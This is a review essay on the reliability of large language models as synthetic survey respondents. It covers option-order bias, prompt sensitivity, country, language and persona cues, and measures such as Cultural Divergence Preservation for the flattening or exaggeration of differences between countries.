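A survey can produce a misleading result if the model responds to the layout of a question rather than its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey on topics such as sex, income and health insurance, and directly read the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters.

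All the models had a substantial bias toward or away from the letter A. If a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on A whatever A stands for, it seems to represent a population that is 70 per cent male when A is "male", and 70 per cent female when the options are reversed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed this bias by averaging each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models then gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question but were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model closest to the human data, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

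When models are compared with groups of people, a model that spreads its answers evenly will look most similar to the group whose answers are most evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, including the WVS and the Pew polls used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In those polls, the base models seemed to resemble low-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, who are the income, ideological and religious groups with the most evenly spread answers. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and these are the age and marital groups with the least evenly spread answers.

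The apparent resemblance between base models and poorer, moderate Christians may therefore be an artefact. That weakens one argument that post-training caused the liberal tilt, because the base models' answers may not have reflected a stable position. The other evidence on post-training, such as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of open models before and after it, doesn't rest on these polls.

### Changes of format and context

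*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the noise in models' survey answers with differences between countries. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to test three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models.

The first assumption is that a model's answers are stable, meaning they don't depend on trivial features of the survey. The researchers took 180 questions from cross-national surveys, reversed the order of the response scale, and separately varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that, and some shifts were large enough to move a model from one country's position to another's.

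The models also rated pairs of cover letters for technology jobs, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters changed the results greatly when the letters differed in long-term orientation, but hardly at all when they differed in power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy). Survey answers could therefore look stable or unstable depending on which value the researchers tested.

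Extrapolability is the assumption that a match on a few values predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then checked whether a subset of them gave the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance for both model and human data, so the problem isn't specific to models. Matching Japan on individualism is therefore not a good reason to call a model "Japanese".

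The last assumption is steerability, that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from each other. The ratio fell to 1.94 when software searched for a better prompt and included examples of real answers. Even then, another country's population was usually a better stand-in than the model. But the improvement was large enough that a poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of how well the model could do with another. Khan and colleagues caution that the assumptions may hold in particular circumstances and that their results don't show that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

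Text unrelated to the survey can also change the answers. Kovač and colleagues gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten values and one on Hofstede's six dimensions. Before each question they placed either a short conversation on a topic such as chess or grammar, or an encyclopedia paragraph about a genre of music. In another condition, they wrote the questions as computer code. They repeated everything with 50 different orders of the answer options so that order effects wouldn't explain the results.

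The conversation topic significantly changed the scores on all ten values and all six dimensions. Music changed the scores on nine of the values and four of the dimensions, whereas people don't usually report different values after reading about reggae. Questions written in the programming language C++ lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction compared with an ordinary chat.

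A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 models and distinguished two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is how consistently one respondent ranks the ten values across contexts, for instance whether Jack always puts tradition above benevolence. Rank-order stability is how consistently respondents keep their order on a single value across contexts, for instance whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. With no persona, the most stable model had an ipsative correlation of 0.84 between conversation topics. But when models played 50 real-world personas, the highest rank-order correlation was only 0.50, and with 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction it was 0.43.

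Rank-order stability matters more for synthetic respondents, because a simulated population is supposed to reproduce the differences between people. A model can have a fairly consistent default profile and still fail to keep its simulated people consistently different from each other.

### Forced choices and open answers

Most surveys make the respondent choose from a list, and a model may choose an option that it would not have produced unprompted. For example, Khan and colleagues examined an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

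A forced choice could create a preference the model doesn't otherwise have, or it could reveal a slight preference that a midpoint option would hide. The neutral answer may also be a product of post-training. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) argue in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-minded replies, and they turn the questions into practical dilemmas instead.

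Models may give steadier answers to dilemmas than to questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt had a moderate effect on answers to a values questionnaire but very little on decisions in concrete scenarios. However, the two formats may not measure the same thing. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites STONIC, a study of open models that compared each model's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire with the values in its free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between the two rankings of values was about 0.04, so for a typical model they were almost unrelated.

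Other comparisons that Didenko and colleagues review are more encouraging. One found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions, and another found that cultural differences became stronger when the model could answer freely. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different tasks. Stating an opinion on abortion in one's own words is much closer to the survey question than deciding what to do in a story. A researcher who only wants to predict survey results can tolerate a mismatch between a model's survey answers and its free text, because real respondents also answer surveys by choosing from a list. The mismatch is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say that the model has values.

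### How much of the noise researchers can remove

Some of the instability comes from how researchers collect the answers. At a temperature of 0, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51 per cent and "disagree" 49 per cent always answers "agree". If a new wording reverses those figures, every answer changes to "disagree", although each probability has moved by only two percentage points. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for most of their tests, so some of the large shifts they found may reflect small changes in probability.

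Averaging a model's answers helps, but how much depends on what varies between the prompts. Repeating one prompt reduces only the sampling noise. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Varying the wording and the order of the options removes more of the error, provided that the variations shift answers in different directions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data the shifts didn't entirely cancel out, because the combative tone moved the models toward the secular end by 0.51 units on average. Averaging over neutral prompts alone would not have revealed this effect.

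Didenko and colleagues offer the best evidence that models' answers are partly stable. They gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and counted how often each model chose the one associated with, for example, secular values. They then varied the topic and the role the model played, and for 11 of the models they also varied the temperature and the language (English or Russian). Scores shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that answers to 260 WVS items clustered by prompt language more than by model. The two findings are compatible if a change of language moves most models in the same direction.

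A stable order supports claims such as "this model is more secular than that one", but not "this model is close to Finland", because the models' scores change while Finland's stays fixed. Most claims about simulating a country are of the second kind. The order also held only within one format, the two-option scenario, and the STONIC result is a reason not to assume that a questionnaire would give the same order.

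Another remedy is to ask the model to estimate how a population answered, as in a verbalised distribution. The model doesn't have to choose a letter, so a preference for A can't affect its answer. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the average rating that people in 90 societies gave to everyday behaviour. For a subset of the scenarios, they also reworded the question and changed the response scale. Their main findings, including that the models understate differences between societies, held for every model and every version of the question.

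The individual estimates were less stable than the overall findings. When the prompt asked about university students instead of people in general, GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with its original ones across societies. The real ratings by students and by the full samples had a correlation of 0.98, partly because most of the participants were students. GPT-5's estimates therefore differed between the two groups much more than the real ratings did.

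The choice of prompt still matters with newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 questions derived from the WVS to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the framing of the task had a major effect on how well their answers matched people's. Asking for a forecast of how people in a country would answer gave the best results for three of the four models, while asking the model to play a person from that country gave weaker or less stable results.

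## What naming a country, a language or a demographic profile changes

A prompt can specify whom a model should simulate by naming a country, asking in its language, or describing a person who lives there, such as a retired Catholic woman of 70. In an accurate simulation, naming Jordan should move the model's answers toward Jordanians' answers, but only as far as those differ from the model's default answers. If language carries values by itself, asking in Turkish without mentioning Turkey should bring the answers closer to those of Turkish speakers. Describing a person should move the answers away from the national average by as much as such people differ from their compatriots, which may be very little.

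### The first large comparison

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested the country and language cues on one model from Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They asked the questions as written, then with a line asking how someone from a given country would respond (for six countries), and then in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The model translated the questions, and native speakers on the team checked the translations.

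They read the model's probabilities for the answer options and compared them with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each one. The similarity between the model and a country over n questions is

S = (1/n) Σ [1 − JS(P, C)]

where P is the model's distribution for a question, C is the country's, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate this distance, let M be the average of P and C. Then

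JS(P, C) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ C log₂(C/M) )

with the sums taken over the answer options. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "agree strongly" for "agree" costs as much as mistaking it for "disagree strongly".

When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Naming a country generally made the answers most similar to those of people in that country. Changing the language didn't have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

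The answers to individual questions make the country result less impressive. One Pew question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. By default, the model put 0.8 per cent of its probability on "morally unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9 per cent. "Morally acceptable" got only 0.5 per cent, although 42.1 per cent of real Russians chose it. At least 43 per cent of the simulated Russians would have to change their answer to match the real ones, and the similarity for this question is at most 0.49.

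The model justified its answer by citing Russians' conservative views, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. But Russians and Americans chose "morally unacceptable" equally often, so the model had no national difference to reproduce on that option. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations between countries and values, and warn that country prompts can produce stereotypes even as the overall similarity score improves.

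Naming a country in an English prompt can produce a different answer from asking the question in that country's language. When asked whether people should be allowed to call publicly for violent protests or the government should be able to stop them, 57 per cent of Turkish respondents chose the government. The model gave the same answer when an English prompt named Turkey. When the question was in Turkish and named no country, the model chose free speech on the grounds that it is a fundamental human right.

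### Language compared with nationality

Testing one model in three languages gives little basis for dismissing language as a cue. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, first released in November 2025 and since published in *Computational Linguistics*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models in eleven languages, each paired with one country or region. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers used 24 questions from Hofstede's values survey and 39 from the WVS. They chose ten of the WVS questions because countries differ especially strongly on them, which made a language effect easier to detect.

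Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used four versions of each question. Three were in the local language: one with no perspective, one asking for the perspective of "a human", and one asking for that of a specific nationality, such as a Turkish person. The fourth also named the nationality but was in English. They ran every version twelve times on each model, with different temperatures and background instructions, and collected 332,640 responses. Where no official translation existed, they used machine translations that native speakers checked and corrected.

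Naming a nationality and prompting in the country's language both changed the models' answers, but naming the nationality brought them closer to those of the country's respondents. Naming the nationality in the country's language worked no better than naming it in English. Even with these prompts, the models' answers stayed systematically closer to those from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan than to those from the other countries. The pattern was much the same for models built in America, Europe and China.

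Japan seems out of place in a list of otherwise Western countries. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. A model that answers near the middle of most scales will be close to any country with moderate averages, so its closeness to Japan may be weak evidence that it reflects Japanese values. The comparison also covered only eleven countries, so it may have left out a better match.

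Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many countries, so a question in Arabic doesn't tell the model whether to answer like an Egyptian or a Moroccan. Translation can also change the question. The WVS item on "having casual sex" becomes, in the official German version, intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in the Arabic version, sex outside a formal marital relationship. Egyptians answered the Arabic version, so prompting in Arabic should have worked better than prompting in English. Surprisingly, using the local language didn't help when the prompt already named the nationality.

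### What a country's name adds in newer models

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, the July 2026 study in which forecasts generally beat role play, can be used to compare the cues in newer models. It covers 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. The baseline is each model's answer to the plain English question. The study measures how far, on a scale from 0 to 1, this answer is from the responses of people interviewed in that language and country, and how much closer each prompt brings it. For the language-only prompt, the comparison is with everyone the WVS interviewed in that language. Negative numbers below mean the prompt moved the answer further away.

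| Model | Local language only | User says they are from the country | Model answers as someone from the country | Model predicts how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt language made the match with respondents slightly worse for three of the four models. The models' answers did change, by 0.128 on average for Qwen, but they didn't move closer to those of the respondents being simulated. This fits Han and Liu's finding that answers cluster by prompt language, because a model's answers in one language can resemble each other without resembling the answers of people who speak it.

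The gains from naming a country look small. GPT-5.4's best prompt reduced its distance from 0.343 to 0.270, or by about a fifth. However, the distance normally can't reach zero, because each prompt produces a single answer, which the researchers compare with a whole population's answers. In the earlier Thai example, the invented shares for the four levels of happiness were 39, 50, 9 and 2 per cent. The best single answer is "2", and its average distance from people's answers is (0.39 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.02 × 2) / 3, or 0.17. Even a perfect forecaster would score 0.17 if it could give only one answer. Gemini's score also needs a caveat, because the model gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the questions when forecasting, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

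Naming the country helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least in Great Britain, Canada and the United States. For those last three, GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's got worse in every case. About a quarter of Qwen's answers for them improved and about 40 per cent deteriorated. Naming the country also made some close matches worse in the older models that Tao and colleagues studied. The models' default answers are further from Jordan's than from Canada's, which leaves more room for improvement, so the larger gains for Jordan don't mean that models know it better.

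Results also varied by topic. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, the most of any category. The models did much worse on democracy and trust in institutions, and Qwen's forecasts on both topics were slightly worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4 predicted far more institutional trust in India than Indians report and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also overestimated Argentines' and Colombians' optimism about science.

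The model did well on the topics for which countries have a reputation. "Jordanians are religious" is both true and a stereotype, so a correct answer about Jordanians' views on God doesn't show whether the model relied on knowledge or on the stereotype. A correct answer about Chinese people's trust in institutions would be better evidence of knowledge.

The study also tested Jais, an eight-billion-parameter model built for Arabic. Its forecasts for the three Arabic-speaking countries were on average 0.022 worse than its default answers, while GPT-5.4's were 0.114 better. Jais is much smaller than the large commercial systems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its training text from that of its size.

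These improvements are all relative. In absolute terms, Daryani and colleagues find that models from 2026 place a named country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its surveyed position, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

### Profiles within one country

A demographic profile is supposed to recover the differences between people within a country. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and many religions. The study used 214 questions and 2,012 respondents from Wave 7 of the WVS, and formed 98 subgroups by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The model had to give each subgroup's most common answer.

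To find out where the subgroups disagree, they calculated a diversity score for each question:

D = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂ min(S, C)

Here p(m) is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is m, S is the number of subgroups, and C is the number of answer options. For example, the question about attendance at religious services has seven options. Among twelve subgroups defined by sex and age, the most common answer is "once a week" in four, "only on holy days" in one, "less often" in five and "never" in two. The numerator is 1.78 and the denominator is log₂ 7, or 2.81, so D is 0.64. A score of 0 would mean that every subgroup had the same most common answer.

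The average over all 214 questions was only 0.187, and every subgroup had the same most common answer on 49 of them. The subgroups differed most on religious questions and least on questions about trust and social ties.

GPT-4.1, the best of the unmodified models, gave the right answer 57.4 per cent of the time for 48 subgroups defined by two traits. The seven open models, all with at most eight billion parameters, averaged 45.0 per cent. The comparison doesn't report how often a model would be right if it ignored the profile and always gave Singapore's most common answer, which makes these figures hard to interpret. That baseline could be high because the subgroups agree so often, so GPT-4.1's score may reflect accuracy about Singapore as a whole rather than about subgroups such as elderly Malays.

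After training on the answers of 50 other subgroups, however, one of the small models reached 72.0 per cent on the same test. That isn't strong evidence that it learned to combine traits, because the test used the same questions as the training data. That data included the most common answers of Chinese Singaporeans and of Buddhists, so the model could do well on Chinese Buddhists by repeating either group's answers.

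### Telling knowledge from stereotype

One prompt in the Singapore study describes the model as "a typical Singaporean" who is "Chinese, Buddhist". Suppose a researcher uses it to ask how important God is, from 1 to 10. In this invented example, real Singaporeans average 6.5 and Chinese Buddhists average 5.5, so the profile should lower the answer by about one point. Two models each answer 6.4 for a typical Singaporean. With the profile added, model A answers 5.6 and model B answers 2.4.

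Both models' answers moved in the right direction, so a test that checked only the direction would pass both. Dividing the simulated change by the real difference gives 0.8 for model A and 4 for model B. Model B exaggerated a modest difference, perhaps because its training text contains more about Buddhist doctrine, which has no creator god, than about what Buddhists in Singapore tell interviewers. Adding the profile increased model B's error from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

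Model A could still have been right by luck, because some stereotypes are about right. The researcher can check by asking questions on which the subgroup doesn't differ from the country. In the WVS, the most common answer in every Singaporean subgroup was to agree that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. If the "Chinese, Buddhist" profile changes that answer, the model is adding a difference that doesn't exist, as Anthropic's model did for Russia. Questions where the real difference contradicts the group's reputation are a better test, because a model relying on a stereotype would get them wrong. She should also look at the spread of answers, because real Chinese Buddhists disagree about God, and a model relying on a stereotype may give nearly all the simulated ones the same answer.

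Tan and colleagues found that models were generally better at simulating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. Before training, the open models were right 49.4 per cent of the time for Chinese Protestants and 44.4 per cent for Chinese Buddhists, although the survey had 517 Buddhists and only 327 Protestants. For Malays aged 35 to 44, the figure was 38.1 per cent. A model can score higher on one group without knowing more about it. If young Protestants share more of the model's default values, it will match them well even if it ignores the profile.

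Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that using an interview format and suggesting the person's identity through a name helped reduce stereotyping. Larger models weren't always better at this, and the small OLMo-2-7B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B.

### Predicting individual people

Many simulations aim to reproduce individual respondents rather than subgroup averages, and describe each person with a long list of traits. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether the list helps. They gave two small open models the gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity of each of 2,596 American respondents from Wave 7 of the WVS. The models answered 31 WVS questions with each profile and, as a control, without one.

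| Answers | Exact matches, no profile | Exact matches, full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 27.3% | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither difference between the columns was statistically significant. A score that gave partial credit for near misses showed no benefit either. Both models did better than guessing, but they did about as well with no information about the person as with eight facts.

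Adding a demographic profile changed which respondents the models matched. Llama's exact matches rose from 34.7 to 36.6 per cent for low-income respondents and fell from 37.9 to 36.7 per cent for those on medium incomes. A researcher comparing rich and poor Americans would get different results with and without the profiles, even though overall accuracy was nearly the same. The largest changes tended to be in groups with few respondents, where chance affects the results most.

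Llama-2-13B dates from 2023 and Qwen3-4B is very small, so a current frontier model might make better use of the same facts. A more basic objection to drawing conclusions from such a test is that the eight facts may not help anyone, human or machine, guess what a particular American thinks.

### How much a profile can reveal about anyone

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well real people's traits predict their ratings of texts, such as how toxic a tweet is or how polite an email is. In regressions on ten datasets, the traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Traits explained 71.9 per cent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, but those traits included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

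Rating tweets isn't the same as answering the WVS, so these figures don't measure how well demographics predict values. But if demographics explained 10 per cent of the variance in answers to some values question, even the best prediction from a profile would have a correlation of only 0.32 (the square root of 0.10) with people's answers. Its typical error would be about 5 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the national average for everyone. In that case, a model should gain little from the profile, and one whose answers varied greatly with it would be exaggerating the differences between demographic groups.

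Hu and Collier suggest that a fair test compares a model with a regression that uses the same traits, rather than with perfect accuracy. They did this for 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, with 600 respondents and two sets of traits for each question. The better the traits predicted people's answers, the better the models did. One of the best, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81 per cent of the variance that the regression explained, without being given any of the answers it was predicting. No model beat the regression, and where the regression explained less than 10 per cent of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none.

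The regression also helps to identify improvements that have little to do with the person. On one set of toxicity ratings, adding the rater's profile raised the share of variance that Llama-2-70b's predictions explained from 17 to 40 per cent, but the traits themselves explained only about 3 per cent in the same sample. Most of the improvement probably came from something else. Perhaps the longer prompt helped this base model understand the task. Testing the model with randomly chosen profiles would show how much of the gain depends on having the right one.

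Traits that barely predict individuals' answers can still produce clear differences between groups, so the objection doesn't excuse every failure. Suppose Chinese Buddhists, about a quarter of the Singaporean sample, differ from everyone else by an average of 0.3 standard deviations on some question. Being a Chinese Buddhist would then explain less than 2 per cent of the variance between individuals. But with 517 of them in the survey, the difference between the group averages would be about six times its standard error if the survey were a simple random sample. A model that simulates Chinese Buddhists well should reproduce that difference, even though it will often be wrong about individuals.

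We can learn little about the models from the low exact-match scores that Taday Morocho and colleagues report unless we know how well a regression would have predicted the answers from the same eight facts. The difficulty of predicting individuals does less to excuse the models' errors in the Singapore study, because they had to give a subgroup's most common answer, which exists even when its members disagree. Researchers who need accurate predictions for individuals have to give the model more than demographics, for instance by building each persona from the respondent's own answers to other survey questions.

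## Flattened and exaggerated differences between countries

A simulation can come close to every country's average answer and still misrepresent how people differ. Flattening within a group means its simulated members agree more than the real ones do. If all 300 simulated Thais say they are "quite happy", their average may be about right, but the simulation leaves out the Thais who are very happy or unhappy. Flattening between groups means the simulated groups are more alike than the real ones, while caricature means they are less alike.

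Average error doesn't show whether a simulation flattens the differences between countries or exaggerates them. Suppose 80 per cent of people in country A answer yes to a question, and 40 per cent in country B. One simulation gives 70 and 50 per cent, and another gives 90 and 30. Both are wrong by ten points for each country, but the first shrinks the gap between the countries from 40 points to 20, while the second widens it to 60.

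### Measuring the divergence between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare how far apart countries are in a simulation with how far apart they are in the survey. For each question q, they average the response distributions of the N countries, giving every country equal weight:

p̄(q) = (1/N) Σ p(c, q)

Here p(c, q) is the distribution of answers in country c. They then measure how far each country is from this average using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used. Cultural divergence (CD) is the mean over all N countries and K questions:

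CD = (1 / KN) Σ Σ D(p(c, q), p̄(q))

Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the simulated figure as a percentage of the human one:

CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human)

A value below 100 per cent indicates flattening between countries, and a value above 100 indicates caricature.

In the example, the real countries average 60 per cent yes. The divergence from that average is 0.0349 for A and 0.0290 for B, so the human CD is 0.0320. The simulation that gives 70 and 50 per cent has the same average, but its divergences are 0.0079 and 0.0073, with a mean of 0.0076. CDP is therefore 0.0076 / 0.0320, or about 24 per cent, although half of the gap survived. The reason is that for small differences

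D(P, C) ≈ (1 / (8 ln 2)) Σ (P − C)² / M

where the sum runs over the answer options and M is the average of P and C. Halving the difference between P and C divides the divergence by about four. The square root of CDP gives a rough idea of how much of the gap remains, in this case 49 per cent.

The table applies the measure to other simulations of the same two countries.

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Gap (points) | Average error (points) | CDP |
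|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 80% | 40% | 40 | – | 100% |
| Flattened | 70% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 24% |
| Exaggerated | 90% | 30% | 60 | 10 | 247% |
| Both too high | 90% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 121% |
| Countries swapped | 40% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Majority answer only | 100% | 0% | 100 | 30 | 974% |

When the simulated figures for both countries are ten points too high, CDP rises to 121 per cent even though the gap between the countries is correct. This happens because dividing by M gives a difference more weight when few people choose an option, and few people in this simulation answer no. Swapping the two countries' figures gives a perfect score because CDP ignores the direction of the difference.

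The last row shows how flattening within countries can look like caricature. If a model always gives each country's majority answer, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. But if the real figures had been 80 and 60 per cent, the same model would have answered yes for everyone in both countries, and CDP would have been zero.

Chae and colleagues tested the measure by altering real WVS data. When they moved each country's distribution 20 per cent of the way to the average, CDP fell to 62 per cent, close to the 64 per cent that the square rule predicts. The ordinary error this caused was only 0.5 per cent of the median error of the simulations they studied. Even making all six countries identical raised this to only 9.3 per cent. The models' errors were so much larger than the differences between countries that a researcher looking only at error could easily miss the complete loss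 of those differences.

### Country prompts and detailed personas

Chae and colleagues applied the measure to four open-weight models. They used six WVS questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and a 50-item personality test in three of those countries. They simulated 300 respondents per country in three ways. For country prompting, they used nearly the same wording as Tao and colleagues. For short personas, they took one-line descriptions from an existing collection, assigned them to a country, and had a model expand them into profiles. For detailed personas, they drew more than twenty attributes, including religion, income, personality and political leaning, from a fixed list. The CDP values for the WVS questions were as follows.

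| Model | Country prompting | Short persona, expanded | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 68% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 44% | 14% |

With the personality test included, country prompting ranged from 184 to 501 per cent and detailed personas from 14 to 59 per cent. Yet detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. With Qwen3.5-27B on the WVS questions, for example, their error was 0.085, compared with 0.247 for country prompting. A researcher who selected the method with the lowest error would therefore usually have chosen the one that removed most of the differences between countries. These patterns persisted when Chae and colleagues left out any one country or repeated the simulations with other random seeds.

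The flattening may come from the way Chae and colleagues built the detailed personas rather than from the models. They drew the attributes from the same list in the same way for every country, so the simulated Kenyans were about as religious, rich and left-wing as the simulated Germans. In Argyle and colleagues' notation, every country had the same P(B), the mix of backgrounds, so only the country's name could produce differences between countries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sampling each country's attributes from its own population would show how much of the flattening remains.

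The high values for country prompting probably have a different cause. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt, so their answers could differ only through random sampling. If nearly all of them gave one answer and nearly all the simulated Germans gave another, CDP would be high, as in the last row of the earlier table. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) supports this explanation. Its country-prompted answers were much more concentrated than people's, but the simulated countries fell short of their real positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A map position depends only on average answers, while CDP depends on the whole distribution, so the same prompts can move countries too little on the map and still produce CDP values that suggest caricature.

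An overall score near 100 per cent can also hide large errors. Gemma's 99 per cent for short personas averages over countries whose differences it understated and others whose differences it exaggerated. In its answers, India and Australia diverged from the average less than 40 per cent as much as they do in the survey, while Kenya diverged nearly twice as much as it does there. Gemma's error with these personas was 0.331, one of the largest in the study.

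CDP also needs a separate check on direction, such as the correlation between simulated and real country averages. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 for Claude on two outcomes across the 27 member states of the European Union. Correlation doesn't measure the size of differences, so it would still be perfect if a model halved every difference between countries. It also needs a baseline. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), adding a country's name to short demographic profiles brought the simulated country averages closer to those in the European Social Survey, but averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, predicted the real averages better.

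### Too little disagreement, too much difference

Studies of Americans show that a model can both flatten and caricature the same groups. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the demographic and political traits of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. For each person, they generated 30 sets of ratings of social and political groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups ranked in much the same order.

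The results were worse when respondents were separated by party, because averaging over the parties had hidden how much the simulation caricatured each one. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans showed similar exaggerations. Within each party, the simulated respondents also disagreed with each other far less than real people did.

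Both distortions can lead a researcher who uses synthetic respondents to plan a survey to recruit too few people. Bisbee and colleagues considered a test of whether partisans' preference for their own side had grown since 2012. The required sample size is roughly proportional to (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation and d is the change to detect. In the human data, s was 31.4 and d was 7.8, so the researcher would need 129 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. In the simulated data, s was 16.1 and d was 12.5, which implies that 16 would be enough. Halving the standard deviation alone would reduce the estimated sample size to about a quarter, and the exaggerated change reduces it further.

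Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how each trait was related to the ratings. In 48 per cent of cases, the simulated coefficient differed significantly from the human one, and in 32 per cent of those it had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion in about 15 per cent of all cases. The simulation did best on political ideology but overstated the effect of party, and did much worse on traits such as race and income. They considered this an easy test, since it used a famous survey from the country that the model's training data covers best.

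Changing the persona's wording from "You are a…" to "I am a…" reduced the simulated polarisation but increased the overall error. Bisbee and colleagues note that people also exaggerate polarisation when they guess what others think. A model that has learned from such guesses may reproduce an outsider's idea of a Democrat.

### An outsider's view of a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this possibility in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 Americans for studies covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set the output of four models resembled more.

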